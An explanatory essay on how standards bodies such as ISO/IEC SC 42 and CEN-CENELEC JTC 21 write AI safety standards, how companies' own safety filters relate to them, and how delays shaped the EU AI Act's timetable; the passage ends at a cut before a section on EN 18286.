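# Standards Bodies and Company Self-Regulation in AI Safety

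## Who writes safety standards and what companies do without them

A standard is a published document of requirements or guidance for common use. It is voluntary unless a law or contract makes it binding. Standards bodies write standards through committees that work under published rules, on subjects from paper sizes to crash tests. Artificial intelligence is a newer field for them. The companies that develop the most capable AI models have had to settle many safety questions, mostly on their own, before any committee did.

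Suppose a developer is about to release a language model, and its staff worry that someone will trick the model into helping to break into a computer network. They find no standard for how well a model must resist such attempts, so they build a filter, a second program that reads requests and answers and blocks the dangerous ones. They pay people to attack the filter, then pick a pass mark, say one successful attack in a thousand attempts, and release the model once the filter meets it. A rival could choose one in a hundred, or count an "attempt" differently, and no outsider could say which model was safer.

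Committees had started on this problem but had made little progress by June 2026. ISO's project list for its AI committee then included a document on red teaming, which means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses. The project was at stage 20.00, which in ISO's *Stage codes* means that the committee has registered it; drafting has a later code. A related document, with guidance on the risks of generative AI, had reached the committee's first round of comments.

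### Compatibility, measurement and safety

The formal definition of a standard is narrower than everyday use. Roberts and Ziosi quote it in *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?* as a document for common and repeated use, established by consensus and approved by a recognised body. The developer's pass mark, however sensible, is not a standard in this sense because it has neither consensus nor a recognised body's approval.

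Some standards make things fit together. Trains, for example, cannot run from one stretch of track to the next if the gauges differ. Other standards give people a common way to measure. NIST, an American government institute, runs a testing programme that serves the same purpose. Since 2002 it has tested the accuracy of private companies' face-recognition programs, so that buyers can compare results from the same test. Safety standards aim to limit harm, and they can be very detailed. The American rules for children's car seats run to more than 18,000 words, and Ada Lovelace Institute's *What will the role of standards be in AI governance?* (2023) notes that they specify the temperature at which testers must wash the crash dummies' clothes.

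A safety standard that sets a limit on harm needs an agreed way to measure it, because the limit is meaningless unless everyone measures the harm in the same way. But a committee can publish a method for measuring a risk without saying how much of that risk is too much. NTIA's *Role of Standards* (2024), part of a report by an American government agency, warns that if a standard has no threshold, the public cannot infer from compliance that a company has managed the risk acceptably. The agency also found a shortage of agreed standards for evaluating AI systems, and thought the shortage might be worst for foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other products run.

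Companies seldom need to be pushed to make their products compatible, because a firm that adopts a common format can sell to everyone who uses it. Governments had little reason to step in when Blu-ray and HD DVD competed to become the format for high-definition discs. The incentive is weaker for safety. If a developer's filter stops an attack on a hospital network, the hospital gets most of the benefit, while the developer pays for the filter and annoys customers when it blocks harmless requests. Economists call such effects on outsiders externalities. Roberts and Ziosi, who interviewed 50 experts on AI standards, write that standards to prevent harm to outsiders typically need support from regulation, reputation or commercial pressure.

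A developer still benefits from safety in some ways. A scandal can drive away its customers, and in some courts a company that followed a recognised standard can more easily show that it behaved reasonably. But these incentives reflect only the part of the harm that falls on the company itself. Large buyers can add some pressure, and in several industries one dominant customer has forced its suppliers to get certified. Roberts and Ziosi doubt that this will work as well for AI, because developers sell the same model into many sectors and no single buyer has enough influence.

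### The bodies and their members

Seven organisations matter most for what follows. ISO (the International Organization for Standardization) and IEC (the International Electrotechnical Commission) work worldwide and run a joint AI committee. CEN and CENELEC are their European counterparts. ETSI is the European Telecommunications Standards Institute, and IEEE is a professional association of engineers with its own standards arm. NIST, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, is part of the United States government.

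| Body | Members | Who votes | AI committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO and IEC | National standards bodies | One vote per country | SC 42 |
| CEN and CENELEC | National standards bodies in Europe | One position per country, with weighted votes on some decisions | JTC 21 |
| ETSI | Companies, universities, public bodies, civil society groups | Member organisations | A coordination group for 15 sub-groups |
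| IEEE | Engineers and organisations | Individuals or organisations, depending on the project | Several working groups |
| NIST | None | Nobody; the institute decides | None; it publishes a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework |

SC 42 dates from 2017. In *European standardization in flux*, Hennessy and Mügge count 51 participating countries and 26 observers. By November 2025 it had about 82 AI standards published or in preparation, compared with about 40 for JTC 21 and 56 for ETSI, whose documents deal mostly with telecoms and cybersecurity. These totals don't show how many of the documents would help the developer with its filter.

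Companies have no vote in SC 42 and work through their national committee, which sends experts and forms the country's position. INCITS's *Artificial Intelligence* lists IBM, Intel, Microsoft and Nvidia among the American committee's participants. In Europe, CEN-CENELEC similarly ask each national member to consult its committees at home and agree on one position before the final vote. A large company with offices in several countries can therefore take part in several national discussions, while a small charity may struggle to staff one.

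The European bodies also have a legal role. The EU regulation on standardisation (European Union, 2012) names CEN, CENELEC and ETSI as the organisations that adopt European standards. They write harmonised standards at the European Commission's request to support EU laws such as the AI Act.

Industry consortia differ from formal standards bodies, though their documents can look much the same. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, publishes technical reports, and MLCommons, an engineering consortium, publishes benchmarks. Their members decide whom to admit and how to reach decisions, and no country is entitled to a seat. ISO and IEC have more standing, partly because a World Trade Organization agreement encourages governments to base technical regulations on international standards. ISO lists MLCommons as a liaison organisation of SC 42, in a category that allows it to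 comment and propose new projects but not to vote. Several of the experts whom Roberts and Ziosi interviewed attributed part of the low uptake of formal standards to their overlap with consortium papers.

### One document from proposal to publication

ISO/IEC 42001 is a standard for AI management systems, the policies and procedures an organisation uses to govern its work with AI. The earliest date in its AI Standards Hub entry, *ISO/IEC 42001:2023*, is 26 August 2020. The standard followed the usual route, but the voting rules below come from ISO/IEC's current procedural rulebook, the Directives (2026), and some periods were different at the time.

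A project starts as a proposal, usually from a national body. The participating members have 12 weeks to vote. Two-thirds of those voting must approve, and a no vote without a stated reason does not count. In a committee the size of SC 42, at least five of the approving countries must also promise to provide experts. If the proposal passes, a working group of experts writes the draft. ISO expects these experts to act as individuals, regardless of which country nominated them.

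The draft next goes to the full committee, where national bodies have at least eight weeks to comment. The committee must respond to every comment, and it may go through several drafts before the chair, who has a good deal of power at this stage, finds that there is consensus. Consensus means general agreement without sustained opposition on important points. It need not be unanimous, so a member who still disagrees but stops objecting does not prevent it. The committee's leadership judges whether an objection is "sustained" and whether an important part of the interests concerned supports it. Objectors have a right to a hearing and an appeal, but they have no veto.

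The draft then goes to public enquiry, where outsiders can read it. For 42001, the draft stage began on 9 November 2022, and people in Britain could comment until 2 January 2023 through a free account with the British standards body. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI Standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) explains that stakeholders in any CEN-CENELEC country may comment on a draft without belonging to their national body.

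National bodies have 12 weeks to vote on the enquiry draft. To pass, it needs two-thirds of the votes from participating members to be in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes to be against, excluding abstentions and votes against that lack technical comments. The limit on votes against is often the harder requirement to meet. If all 51 participating members of SC 42 voted and no other country did, 34 votes in favour would meet the two-thirds requirement, but the draft would need 39 to pass because 13 votes against would be more than a quarter.

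The final vote has the same thresholds and allows no technical changes. Voting on 42001 ran from 6 October to 1 December 2023, according to the cover of the final draft, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Management system* (2023). Publication followed on 18 December, nearly three years and four months after that first date in 2020. That is close to the limit under the current rules, which require the central office to cancel any project that has not reached the final-vote stage within 36 months, with one extension of up to a year. Adoption in Europe took longer. The catalogue entry in iTeh Standards' *Information technology* (2026) lists May 2026 as the publication date for Slovenia's version of the European edition.

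### What the finished document requires

ISO/IEC 42001 sets process requirements, which oblige an organisation to follow stated procedures whatever result they give, so it would not have given the developer its pass mark. It has sections on risk assessment, internal audit and management review. ISO describes it as a practical way to manage AI risks across an organisation, rather than looking at the details of particular applications. A rule that a restaurant must write down its fridge temperature every morning is a process requirement, whereas a performance requirement would state a result that anyone with a thermometer can test, such as keeping the fridge below five degrees.

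In a standard, "shall" marks a requirement, while "should" marks guidance that a company can choose not to follow and still claim to comply.

Conformity assessment means checking that a product or organisation meets the requirements. The supplier or a third party may do it. An auditor who certifies a developer under 42001 checks that the developer has procedures for assessing and treating risk, and that it follows them. The auditor has no common limit to check the filter against, so a developer with a valid certificate may still have decided for itself how many successful attacks are acceptable.

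The filter is a proprietary mitigation, a protective measure that one company designs, controls and may keep secret. An email provider's spam filter is a familiar example. The provider has a fair reason to hide the rules, since spammers could use them to evade the filter, and an AI developer can make the same argument. But secrecy means outsiders have to take much of the filter's quality on trust. Self-regulation is the practice of companies setting rules for themselves, alone or through an industry group. Its best-known products in AI are frontier safety frameworks, published policies that state which dangerous capabilities a developer tests for and what it will do if it finds them.

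### Four relations between a company's measure and a standard

Once a committee takes up the problem that the developer's filter addresses, four things can happen to the filter, with very different consequences for everyone else.

The developer may use the filter as a stopgap while the committee works, then test against the standard once it is published and give up its private pass mark. This is the good outcome, but it requires a committee that finishes and a developer willing to change a system it is already satisfied with.

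A standards committee may adopt a developer's own method or threshold as the standard. No rule forbids this, and the ISO/IEC Directives mention descriptions of commercial products among the ordinary sources of a standard's content. The committee gets a text that somebody has tried in practice, but it also adopts one company's view of what counts as harm, and competitors then have to build to a rival's design.

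A third possibility is that the filter *delays the standard*. A developer with a working filter has less reason to lend its experts to a committee, and some reason to oppose any draft that would force it to rebuild. To finish the standard, the committee needs those experts and needs the opposition to fade. This is the hardest of the four possibilities to prove, because committees are slow anyway and one would have to show that the standard would have come sooner without the filter.

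Finally, the filter may *replace the standard*, so that no common document ever appears. This can happen without anyone conspiring, because the Directives require a committee to cancel a project, or turn it into another type of document, if it would finish so late that companies will have adopted an alternative. The rule is reasonable for a disc format, where the format the market chooses can serve the same purpose as a standard. It is riskier for safety, since the alternative may be five secret filters, each with a different pass mark.

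A company's safety measure pre-empts an official standard if it becomes the standard, fixing its content in advance, or replaces it by making it seem unnecessary. A measure's relation to the standard can also change over time. If a developer builds a filter in good faith as a temporary measure until a standard is ready, and the committee then drops the project, the filter becomes a replacement even if the company hasn't changed it.

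## How a committee writes a requirement when experts disagree about safety

Karnofsky (2023), in *Seeking (Paid) Case Studies on Standards*, offered researchers at least $75 an hour to study how other industries had set their safety standards. He expected AI to need more than a checklist. A rule might, for example, require stronger protections for a model that clearly has a dangerous ability than for one that barely has it. On the discussion site LessWrong, a commenter on the post raised a more basic problem, writing that nobody really knows how to verify that a sufficiently powerful AI system is safe and that experts disagree about what evidence would be enough.

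Koen Holtman, a member of JTC 21, the European committee that writes standards for the AI Act, thought this difficulty was smaller than it looked. He replied that a committee can always decide not to agree. If its experts can't settle on a way to verify that some kind of system is safe enough, the standard will contain no way for that system to comply. A company that must comply by law can't then sell the system in the EU or, if it runs online, let anyone in the EU use it. He added that the worst systems are the easiest to deal with, because when a technique is well known to make a system wildly unpredictable, experts soon agree that they can't define a test for it.

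On this account, disagreement among experts holds up the product rather than the standard. That would be reassuring, but it depends on four premises:

1. The law requires companies to comply with the standard.
2. Where the standard has no method for a system, the answer is "no" rather than "anything goes".
3. The law already applies while the experts disagree.
4. Committee members will accept a text that shuts out their own products.

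### Can a gap in the standard stop a product?

In the same reply, Holtman qualified the claim about the law, writing that a company that cannot comply with the standards has several other legal options under the AI Act, though none lets it escape expert scrutiny altogether. Pouget, Holtman and Emborg (2023) wrote in a 2025 update of their guide, *Standard Setting*, that use of the standards is voluntary and a company may work from its own reading of the law. A company that does so gives up the presumption of conformity, the legal assumption that whoever follows an officially cited standard meets the requirements it covers, and has to persuade the authorities some other way. A gap in the standard therefore makes selling the system slower and riskier, but not illegal.

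The Commission's first request to the committee also covers only high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Providers of general-purpose language models have separate duties, explained in a code of practice. A refusal by JTC 21 would not by itself keep such a model off the market.

When a standard doesn't say how to test a system, the wording of the surrounding requirements determines whether that omission rules the system out. A system that nobody knows how to test will fail a requirement to pass a named test, but it can meet one that only obliges the supplier to assess the risk and decide whether it is acceptable.

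IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic systems that perform safety functions, comes closest to Holtman's description. Pouget and Zuhdi report in *AI and Product Safety Standards Under the EU AI Act* (2024) that the standard's part on software recommends against AI in safety-critical systems, because engineers cannot verify an AI system piece by piece as they can ordinary code. But the committee did not simply leave AI out, since it had to agree on that recommendation and write it down.

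By contrast, medical devices reached the market even though no standard covered the AI in them. Pouget and Zuhdi count 240 AI-based devices that received the CE mark, which shows conformity with European rules, between 2015 and March 2020. Most of these devices did narrow tasks and had learned from closed datasets, so regulators felt able to judge them without a standard, and may well have judged correctly.

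A committee may even leave out a subject to save the rest of the document. Pouget and colleagues note that a working group can drop material that has proved very controversial, and that the standard may then no longer cover everything the Commission requested. Companies then go back to interpreting the law on that subject for themselves.

Holtman's argument also depends on the law applying before the experts agree. Telecoms companies need a finished standard before they can sell a product. Etienne Chaponniere of Qualcomm, a chip company, said on a panel transcribed in Digital Watch's *Setting the Rules* (2026) that they can't ship a product that doesn't comply, because it has to work with everyone else's. AI safety standards, he said, tend to come after the products. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) has also postponed some of the AI Act's heaviest duties. If lawmakers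 wait for a late standard, disagreement on the committee gives companies more time to sell products without one.

Lawmakers can also take the job away from the committee. The European Commission's *Article 41* page sets out when the Commission may write "common specifications", and a passage of the Act reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 40* describes them as an exceptional fallback, for example when a standard is late. Once a specification exists, a company that departs from it must justify that its own solution is at least equivalent. According to Pouget and colleagues, as of mid-2025 the Commission had not said that it would use this power.

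The last difficulty is the committee's membership. Corporate Europe Observatory (2025), a campaign group, told the European Commission that it had identified 143 participants in JTC 21. More than half came from companies or consultancies, 16% from academia and 9% from civil society. A code of conduct obliges the experts to work for the net benefit of Europe, even against the preferences of whoever pays their salary and travel. That is hard to do when their employer's main product is at stake. Hallensleben (2025), in slides on the committee's work, lists "fundamental divergences" between safety and security specialists, EU and non-EU companies, and firms that supply AI and firms that use it. The experts have to come close to unanimity to settle a text, according to *Generative AI and international standardization*.

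With a threshold that high, a determined group of companies can block a sentence that bans their products. Holtman could answer that nobody needs to vote for a ban, because failing to agree on a test has the same effect. But the members who want to sell can propose a weaker clause that everybody can sign, and those who wanted a strict one may prefer it to none. His argument holds where a law makes the standard compulsory, the standard demands a measured result, and the system is so erratic that nobody on the committee will defend it. In other cases, a committee that can't agree on a test can write something else.

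### Five ways to write the clause

Take the developer whose filter is supposed to stop a language model from helping with computer break-ins. Its committee cannot agree on how safe is safe enough. It could still write a clause in any of these forms:

| Form | What the clause might say | What compliance assures | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical limit | No more than one test attack in 1,000 shall succeed | A known result on a known test | Real attacks differ from the test |
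| Prescribed technique | A second program shall screen every answer | The safeguard exists | A poor filter passes, and a better method may not |
| Process requirement | The supplier shall assess the risk of misuse before each release and record its decision | Somebody considered the risk and left a record | The decision may be a bad one |
| Documented safety argument | The supplier shall submit a written case, with evidence, that the model is safe enough for its use | A reviewer found the reasoning convincing | The reviewer may lack skill, time or independence |
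| Value left to the supplier | The supplier shall set a maximum success rate for attacks and stay below it | The supplier meets its own target | The target may be lax |

Numerical limits work well in older fields. A food standard can set a limit on lead in parts per million. The European Commission's specifications for tests that diagnose HIV or the virus behind Covid-19 set out how many experiments to run, whether experts or laypeople should carry them out, what to record, and which scores a test must exceed. Pouget and Zuhdi cite these as an example of how little ambiguity a specification can leave. Pouget and colleagues think the AI Act's standards are unlikely to contain such numbers because the field is too diverse and the experts lack decades of experience with stable products.

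Even a committee free of commercial pressure could leave numerical thresholds out of a standard. Pouget and Zuhdi found that standards writers at CEN and CENELEC were reluctant to set limits for risks to fundamental rights because they felt they lacked both the expertise and the authority. Consumer and digital rights groups shared this reluctance because they wanted such decisions to stay with democratic institutions.

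Engineers who disagree about an acceptable accident rate may still agree that a dangerous machine needs a second circuit to shut it down, so a committee can avoid part of the argument by prescribing a technique. IEC 61508 assigns each safety function to one of four levels, according to the risk if it fails, and lists the measures for each level. The car and medical software industries have similar schemes. These schemes rely on engineers being able to divide ordinary software into parts, check each part, and then check the combination. Nobody can yet divide a large language model this way, so a committee would have less reason to believe that its list of measures produces a safe result.

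A documented safety argument, often called a safety case, leaves more room for judgement. The supplier explains why its product is safe enough for a particular use, and a reviewer looks for flaws in the argument. The committee doesn't have to foresee every design, but it has to trust the reviewers, and two reviewers may reach different decisions about the same filter. Pouget and Zuhdi recommend that the EU invest in AI experts for its regulators and product assessors, since vague standards leave more for them to judge. If a filter's design is secret, the reviewer would also need access to it, which the developer may resist.

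A requirement that lets the supplier set the value is the easiest kind to agree on, and it can look much stricter than it is. IEEE 7001, a standard on the transparency of autonomous systems, defines five tiers that an assessor can measure objectively. But it doesn't tie the tiers to risks, so it doesn't specify which tier a medical system needs or which is enough for a toy. Pouget and Zuhdi find a similar gap in ISO's general risk standards and NIST's AI framework, which require an organisation to determine how much risk is acceptable but give no useful guidance on how to do it.

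If none of these forms gets enough support, the committee can publish a lower grade of document. ISO uses technical specifications for subjects on which experts have not yet reached consensus, and ISO and IEC have chosen that grade for a document on AI in safety functions. *Standardised bias?* points out that two early documents on data quality and bias, which JTC 21 approved, are not full standards either. Using a lower grade is an honest way to record that experts still disagree, provided that readers notice the label.

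### How much 3,000 clean tests can prove

Suppose the committee does try for a number, and the developer runs 3,000 test attacks on its model, none of which succeeds. Let *p* be the true share of attacks that succeed. If the tests are independent and drawn at random, the chance that all *n* attacks fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which this chance falls to 5%, since any higher rate would produce a run with no successes less than one time in twenty. The bound is very close to 3/*n*, or 0.1% for 3,000 tests, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

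For 3,000 clean tests the bound is 0.1%, which only just meets the developer's pass mark of one successful attack in a thousand. One failure in the 3,000 would raise the bound to about 0.16%, and the developer would then need a run of roughly 4,750 tests with no more than one failure to claim 0.1%.

At a failure rate of 0.1%, 10,000 out of ten million requests of the same kind would get through. The true rate may be far lower, but 3,000 tests can't establish that. To support a limit of one in a million, the developer would need about three million tests without a failure, and it would have to repeat them whenever it changed the model enough to make the old results doubtful.

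The tests must also be independent, but testers often write a few dozen basic attacks and vary the wording. If 3,000 prompts come from 30 templates, and all the versions of a template succeed or fail together, the developer has in effect run 30 tests, and the bound is 10%, not 0.1%. A language model may also answer the same request differently each time, so one safe answer doesn't prove that the next will be safe. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (Bisconti and Galisai, 2026) lists this randomness, dependence on data and immature evaluation methods among the reasons AI is unusually hard to standardise.

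Even if the statistics are perfect, the bound fails against an adversary, because it applies only to requests drawn in the same way as the tests, and an attacker doesn't draw requests at random. Suppose the filter misses anything written in one obscure cipher, which appears in one ordinary request in ten million. A random sample of 3,000 has about a 0.03% chance of including it, so the developer will almost certainly report no failures. An attacker who discovers the cipher can then succeed every time, and if he posts it online, so can everyone else. The developer's figure would be accurate for the average request but wouldn't show what this attacker can do.

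More random tests would not help much, because they would rarely hit the weakness, while an attacker would search for it. A committee could instead base the requirement on effort, for example by requiring that ten skilled testers with 200 hours and full access to the filter fail to find a way through. This is more relevant because it gives some idea of how much work an attack would take. But the committee would still have to resolve disagreements about who counts as skilled, whether 200 hours is enough, and what to do about attackers who have no deadline.

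Rebecca Weiss, the head of the benchmarking consortium MLCommons, said on the panel that Digital Watch reported that a benchmark can estimate uncertainty under defined assumptions, but that different sectors may accept different levels of risk and the question of what is good enough recurs. A committee that agreed on every formula above would still have to decide what is good enough.

### Certificates for good procedure

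ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management standard from 2023, avoids the disagreement about safety by certifying the organisation's procedures. To get a certificate, a company must assign responsibility for AI risks, assess them, document its decisions, monitor performance and respond when problems emerge. Anda Bologa of CEPA, a think tank, lists Amazon's cloud business AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and IBM among the companies with certificates.

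Private certification bodies, not ISO, do the audits, and a second standard, ISO/IEC 42006, has set requirements for those bodies since 2025. An accreditation service can then check the certifier. In January 2026 the British service accredited the British Standards Institution as the first certification body under its scheme for ISO/IEC 42001.

A certificate has some value even without a common limit for the filter. Suppose an employee reports a way around the filter. In a badly run company, the report may sit in an inbox for weeks because nobody is responsible for it. An auditor under 42001 should notice that nobody is responsible, or that the company never follows up on such reports. The auditor would have much less to object to if the right person read the report on time, recorded it and judged the risk acceptable.

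Bologa says the 42001 certificate doesn't guarantee that ChatGPT will be accurate or that nobody can misuse Claude. It may also apply to only part of a company's AI operations, as it does for AWS, Google and Microsoft, so customers have to check whether it covers the product they are buying. EN 18286, a European quality management standard from July 2026, overlaps with 42001 but serves specific legal duties, and neither replaces the other.

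Defenders of process requirements say, with good reason, that good procedure is the most that experts can agree on now. A developer may change its model several times in a year, and some of the experts whom Roberts and Ziosi interviewed worried that a model's certificate could lose its value soon after it was issued. A certificate for the organisation lasts longer. Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, argued on the same panel as Weiss that process standards are relatively future-proof, while particular evaluations have to change as models improve. Good records would also help a later committee see what companies had tested and what had gone wrong.

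A question that a committee sets aside can stay open for a long time. Gornet argues in a thesis that standards organisations play it safe by writing in general terms, which spares them hard choices about values. Their documents then repeat principles from ethics charters without turning them into measures that a company can apply. The Ada Lovelace Institute similarly concluded that neither the AI Act nor its standards seem likely to answer the difficult legal and political questions the Act raises. Companies may therefore end up deciding the details that lawmakers left to the committee.

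The defence is also weaker than it looks because experts who can't agree on the right threshold might still agree that each developer should publish the one it uses and the test behind it. That would also be a process requirement, and nobody would have to decide whether one successful attack in a thousand is acceptable. Customers could at least see which developer had chosen one in a thousand and which had chosen one in a hundred. A developer has good reasons to keep the filter's rules secret, but publishing a failure rate would help an attacker far less than publishing those rules.

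### Fifty interviews about fairness

The best evidence on how committees handle such disagreements comes from another subject, fairness in language models. Oxford researchers Roberts and Ziosi chose it because people had worked on algorithmic bias for years before language models made the problem harder. A researcher can count the outcomes of a program that sorts job applicants into "interview" and "reject". But a language model produces text for thousands of purposes, so it may be unfair in the stories it tells about a group as well as in the decisions it supports.

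The study deliberately included interviewees with different interests because standards writers have a stake in more standards. It drew on people who write standards in the traditional bodies, people in rival institutions such as business consortia, and people in governments and companies who use the results. One interviewee said that to some standards writers, "everything looks like a nail that needs to be hammered by the ISO". A sample like this is good for finding the range of problems but can't show how common each one is, and the study doesn't present fairness as representative of all AI standards. Interviews were almost the only option because many standards bodies don't publish who proposed or drafted a document, and no public dataset records who uses it.

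The interviewees generally thought international standards could help, and they respected the procedures of the established bodies. But they had doubts about whether companies would adopt the standards, whether committees could handle questions of value, who took part, and whether the process could keep up with the technology.

Committees struggle with disagreements about values because they expect members to argue on technical grounds. An ISO/IEC report on bias, for instance, treats bias as a special case of inaccuracy and doesn't deal directly with fairness. That makes agreement easier but leaves out much of what people were arguing about. An international committee can also agree on how to calculate a ratio but be unable to set a limit on it. Under the American four-fifths rule, if an employer selects 50% of applicants from the most successful group, a rate below 40% for another group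 may indicate discrimination. One interviewee said that a system built to a standard with this rule would be illegal to deploy in Britain because equality law there is different.

Participation was unequal. One interviewee said that large technology companies pay experts to spend 80 hours a week on standards, while civil society experts struggle to find five. Another estimated that a newcomer needs more than 18 months to become comfortable with the process. Interviewees also described OpenAI and several other developers of advanced AI as largely absent. Digital Watch reported that OpenAI's AI standards lead spoke on a panel in February 2026, so the interviewees' description may already be out of date.

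Bringing in more people slowed an already slow process. Many new participants could not attend regularly, and interviewees complained that newcomers reopened subjects on which the committee had nearly reached consensus. The faster procedures risk weaker review, because an outside organisation can submit a specification it has already written and the committee scrutinises it less. A standards body will therefore have trouble combining broad participation, speed and careful review.

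Roberts and Ziosi conclude that standards bodies should focus on "trailing-edge" problems, which experts already understand fairly well, and write general requirements for process and management. Consortia and government AI safety institutes would develop the detailed tests, which they can revise more quickly. A standard might then require a developer to evaluate its model, and a consortium's benchmark would supply the method.

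This is a sensible division of the technical work, and it may suit misuse better than fairness. Almost everyone agrees that a model shouldn't help someone break into a hospital's network, whereas people disagree about what counts as a fair outcome. But the committee and its partners would still have to decide how many successful attacks are too many. If they leave that to a consortium, its developer members may be setting a limit for their own products. A government or a consumer group can push for a strict limit from inside a national delegation, but it may not be a member of the consortium.

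## The European AI standards committee and its results

JTC 21, the European committee for AI standards, has had to write its standards to a legal timetable. CEN and CENELEC set it up in 2021. Their members are the national standards bodies of 34 countries, including Britain, which stayed in both organisations after leaving the EU. By mid-October 2026, one of the committee's standards for the AI Act had taken legal effect.

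### From a phrase in the law to a cited standard

The AI Act treats software for ranking job applicants as high-risk. Article 9 requires the risk that remains after the company selling it has taken precautions to be "acceptable", but doesn't specify how much risk that is. The company therefore can't tell from the law alone whether its software meets this requirement.

A harmonised standard is supposed to turn such phrases into something an engineer can work with. The European Commission first sends the standards bodies a request that tells them what legal requirements to cover. For the AI Act, the request names ten subjects, including risk management, the quality of datasets, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Working groups in JTC 21 then write the drafts. Commission officials attend the meetings and try to catch problems early, but the Commission says they take no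 part in the drafting.

As at ISO, a finished draft normally goes through a public enquiry with a vote, then a revision, then a formal vote. If the draft passes, CEN and CENELEC publish it as a standard, but it has no special legal effect until the Commission has checked that it matches the Act and cited it in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette. An annex to the standard shows which clause covers which legal requirement.

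From then on, anyone who follows the standard has the presumption of conformity, so if the authorities think the hiring software breaks the law, they have to prove it. According to the European Commission's request, the presumption covers only the legal requirements that the standard covers. A cited standard on human oversight, for example, would not help the company show that its software is accurate enough.

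The Commission's fallback is to adopt common specifications through an implementing act, a legal act that fills in the details of an existing law. A company that follows them gets the same presumption. In theory this gives the Commission leverage over a slow committee, since members who don't finish may have to accept a text that somebody else wrote. But the threat works only if members believe it, and they may doubt it because the Commission would need experts to write the specifications, and many of the best-qualified people are already on JTC 21.

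### How the standards fell behind

The Commission made its first request in May 2023 and gave CEN and CENELEC until April 2025, according to a working document of the Council of the European Union. The AI Act didn't appear in the Official Journal until July 2024, so the experts spent much of the first year writing technical requirements for a law whose final wording they didn't have. The Commission adopted a new request with a new deadline in the second quarter of 2025.

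The committee also lost more than a year to an argument about quality management, according to *Bias baked in*, a January 2025 investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory drawing on interviews with over ten people active in European AI standards. One expert told the group that large American technology companies had pushed JTC 21 to adopt ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management standard for which several of them now hold certificates. Opponents objected that 42001 covers an organisation and its processes, whereas the AI Act regulates products.

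They also found that "risk" had different meanings in the two texts. In ISO's standard it is risk to the organisation, which a company may weigh against profit and opportunity, while in the Act it is risk to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. A hiring program that unfairly rejects older applicants might be a small risk in ISO's sense, if nobody is likely to sue, but a serious one in the Act's. The committee eventually agreed to write its own standard, going through 42001 line by line and keeping what fitted.

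By October 2025 the original deadline was six months past, and the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC intervened to make the standards available by the last quarter of 2026. They asked JTC 21 to form a small drafting group of experts already active in the work to finish six of the most delayed drafts. The working groups would receive each text for information and final comments before it went to enquiry. The boards also decided that a draft could be published after a positive enquiry vote, without the formal vote.

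The second measure weakens consensus more than it seems to. Suppose the French delegation likes most of a draft but wants one clause to be stricter. Under the usual procedure, it can vote yes and attach a comment, which the committee addresses before the formal vote. If CEN and CENELEC skip the formal vote, they keep the comment for the next version of the standard. France must then either approve a clause it thinks is too weak or vote against the whole document. A trade union or consumer group is worse off, because it has no vote and can influence the draft at that stage only by commenting.

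In CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, the boards defended the measures as exceptional and temporary. They said that every draft would still go through the working groups and an enquiry open to all national members and stakeholders, and that JTC 21 would begin on the next version as soon as the first was out. This defense answers concerns about secrecy well, since nobody loses the chance to read a draft or object to it, but it is weaker on consensus. Companies will build their procedures around the first version, so they will have a reason to resist any change by the time the committee reads the French comment.

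The shortcut may matter less than the argument about it, because EN 18286, the quality management standard that came out of the dispute over 42001, seems to have gone through the full process instead. iTeh Standards records that a formal approval vote on the standard closed on 11 June 2026.

### Lawmakers move the date

Even if everyone met the boards' new target of the last quarter of 2026, the standards would come too late for the Act's duties for high-risk systems, which were due to start on 2 August that year.

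The Commission proposed linking the start of the duties to the availability of standards and other support, ETUC's newsletter reported in December 2025. That would have given JTC 21 some control over when the duties took effect, and given any member who disliked them a reason to work slowly. The resulting law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, instead sets fixed start dates of 2 December 2027 for systems used in sensitive areas such as hiring and policing, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that have their own EU safety laws. The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the duties were originally due to start.

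It is hard to say how much of the postponement was due to the standards. In the preamble, the European Union's lawmakers twice cite late standards as a reason, but both times they also cite member states' delays in setting up the authorities that enforce the Act. Some postponement was therefore likely even with a complete set of standards. The lawmakers also list common specifications, the Commission's fallback for late standards, among the documents that were not ready. Moving the date was easier than writing these specifications.

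These events count against the argument that a system can't be sold until experts agree on how to test it. When the experts ran late, lawmakers postponed the requirements for high-risk systems. The hiring software can stay on the market without meeting them until December 2027, and perhaps longer. A company that has lawfully sold even one unit of a type of system before the cut-off may keep selling that type without new obligations, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. Companies that rebuild their software every few months won't keep this exemption for long, but the later cut-off gives more designs time to qualify.

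A missing standard does delay a product in one case. Some EU product laws let a manufacturer assess its own product if it has followed the harmonised standards for that product. Under the Omnibus, a manufacturer whose product contains high-risk AI can use this option only if it has also followed standards or common specifications that cover *all* the Act's requirements for such systems. If JTC 21 finishes every standard except the one on accuracy, the manufacturer loses the option and has to use an outside assessor. It can still sell the product, but later and at greater cost. This design might seem reasonable to anyone who wants a standards committee to have some power over the market but no veto.

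The Omnibus also bans AI systems that produce realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material, and this ban doesn't depend on any standard. If a system wasn't built for that purpose but foreseeably produces such material, the seller must have "reasonable and adequate" safeguards that reliably prevent it. The preamble gives filters on requests and outputs as examples. Under the preamble, safeguards are adequate if they align with the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the abuse or reduce it sufficiently.

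So the lawmakers were willing to judge a company's filter by its results, even though no committee had set a numerical threshold. An enforcer deciding what "state of the art" means will probably start with what other companies' filters can do. For this kind of harm, industry practice may therefore set the legal requirement before a committee writes a standard.

### What EN 18286 asks of a company

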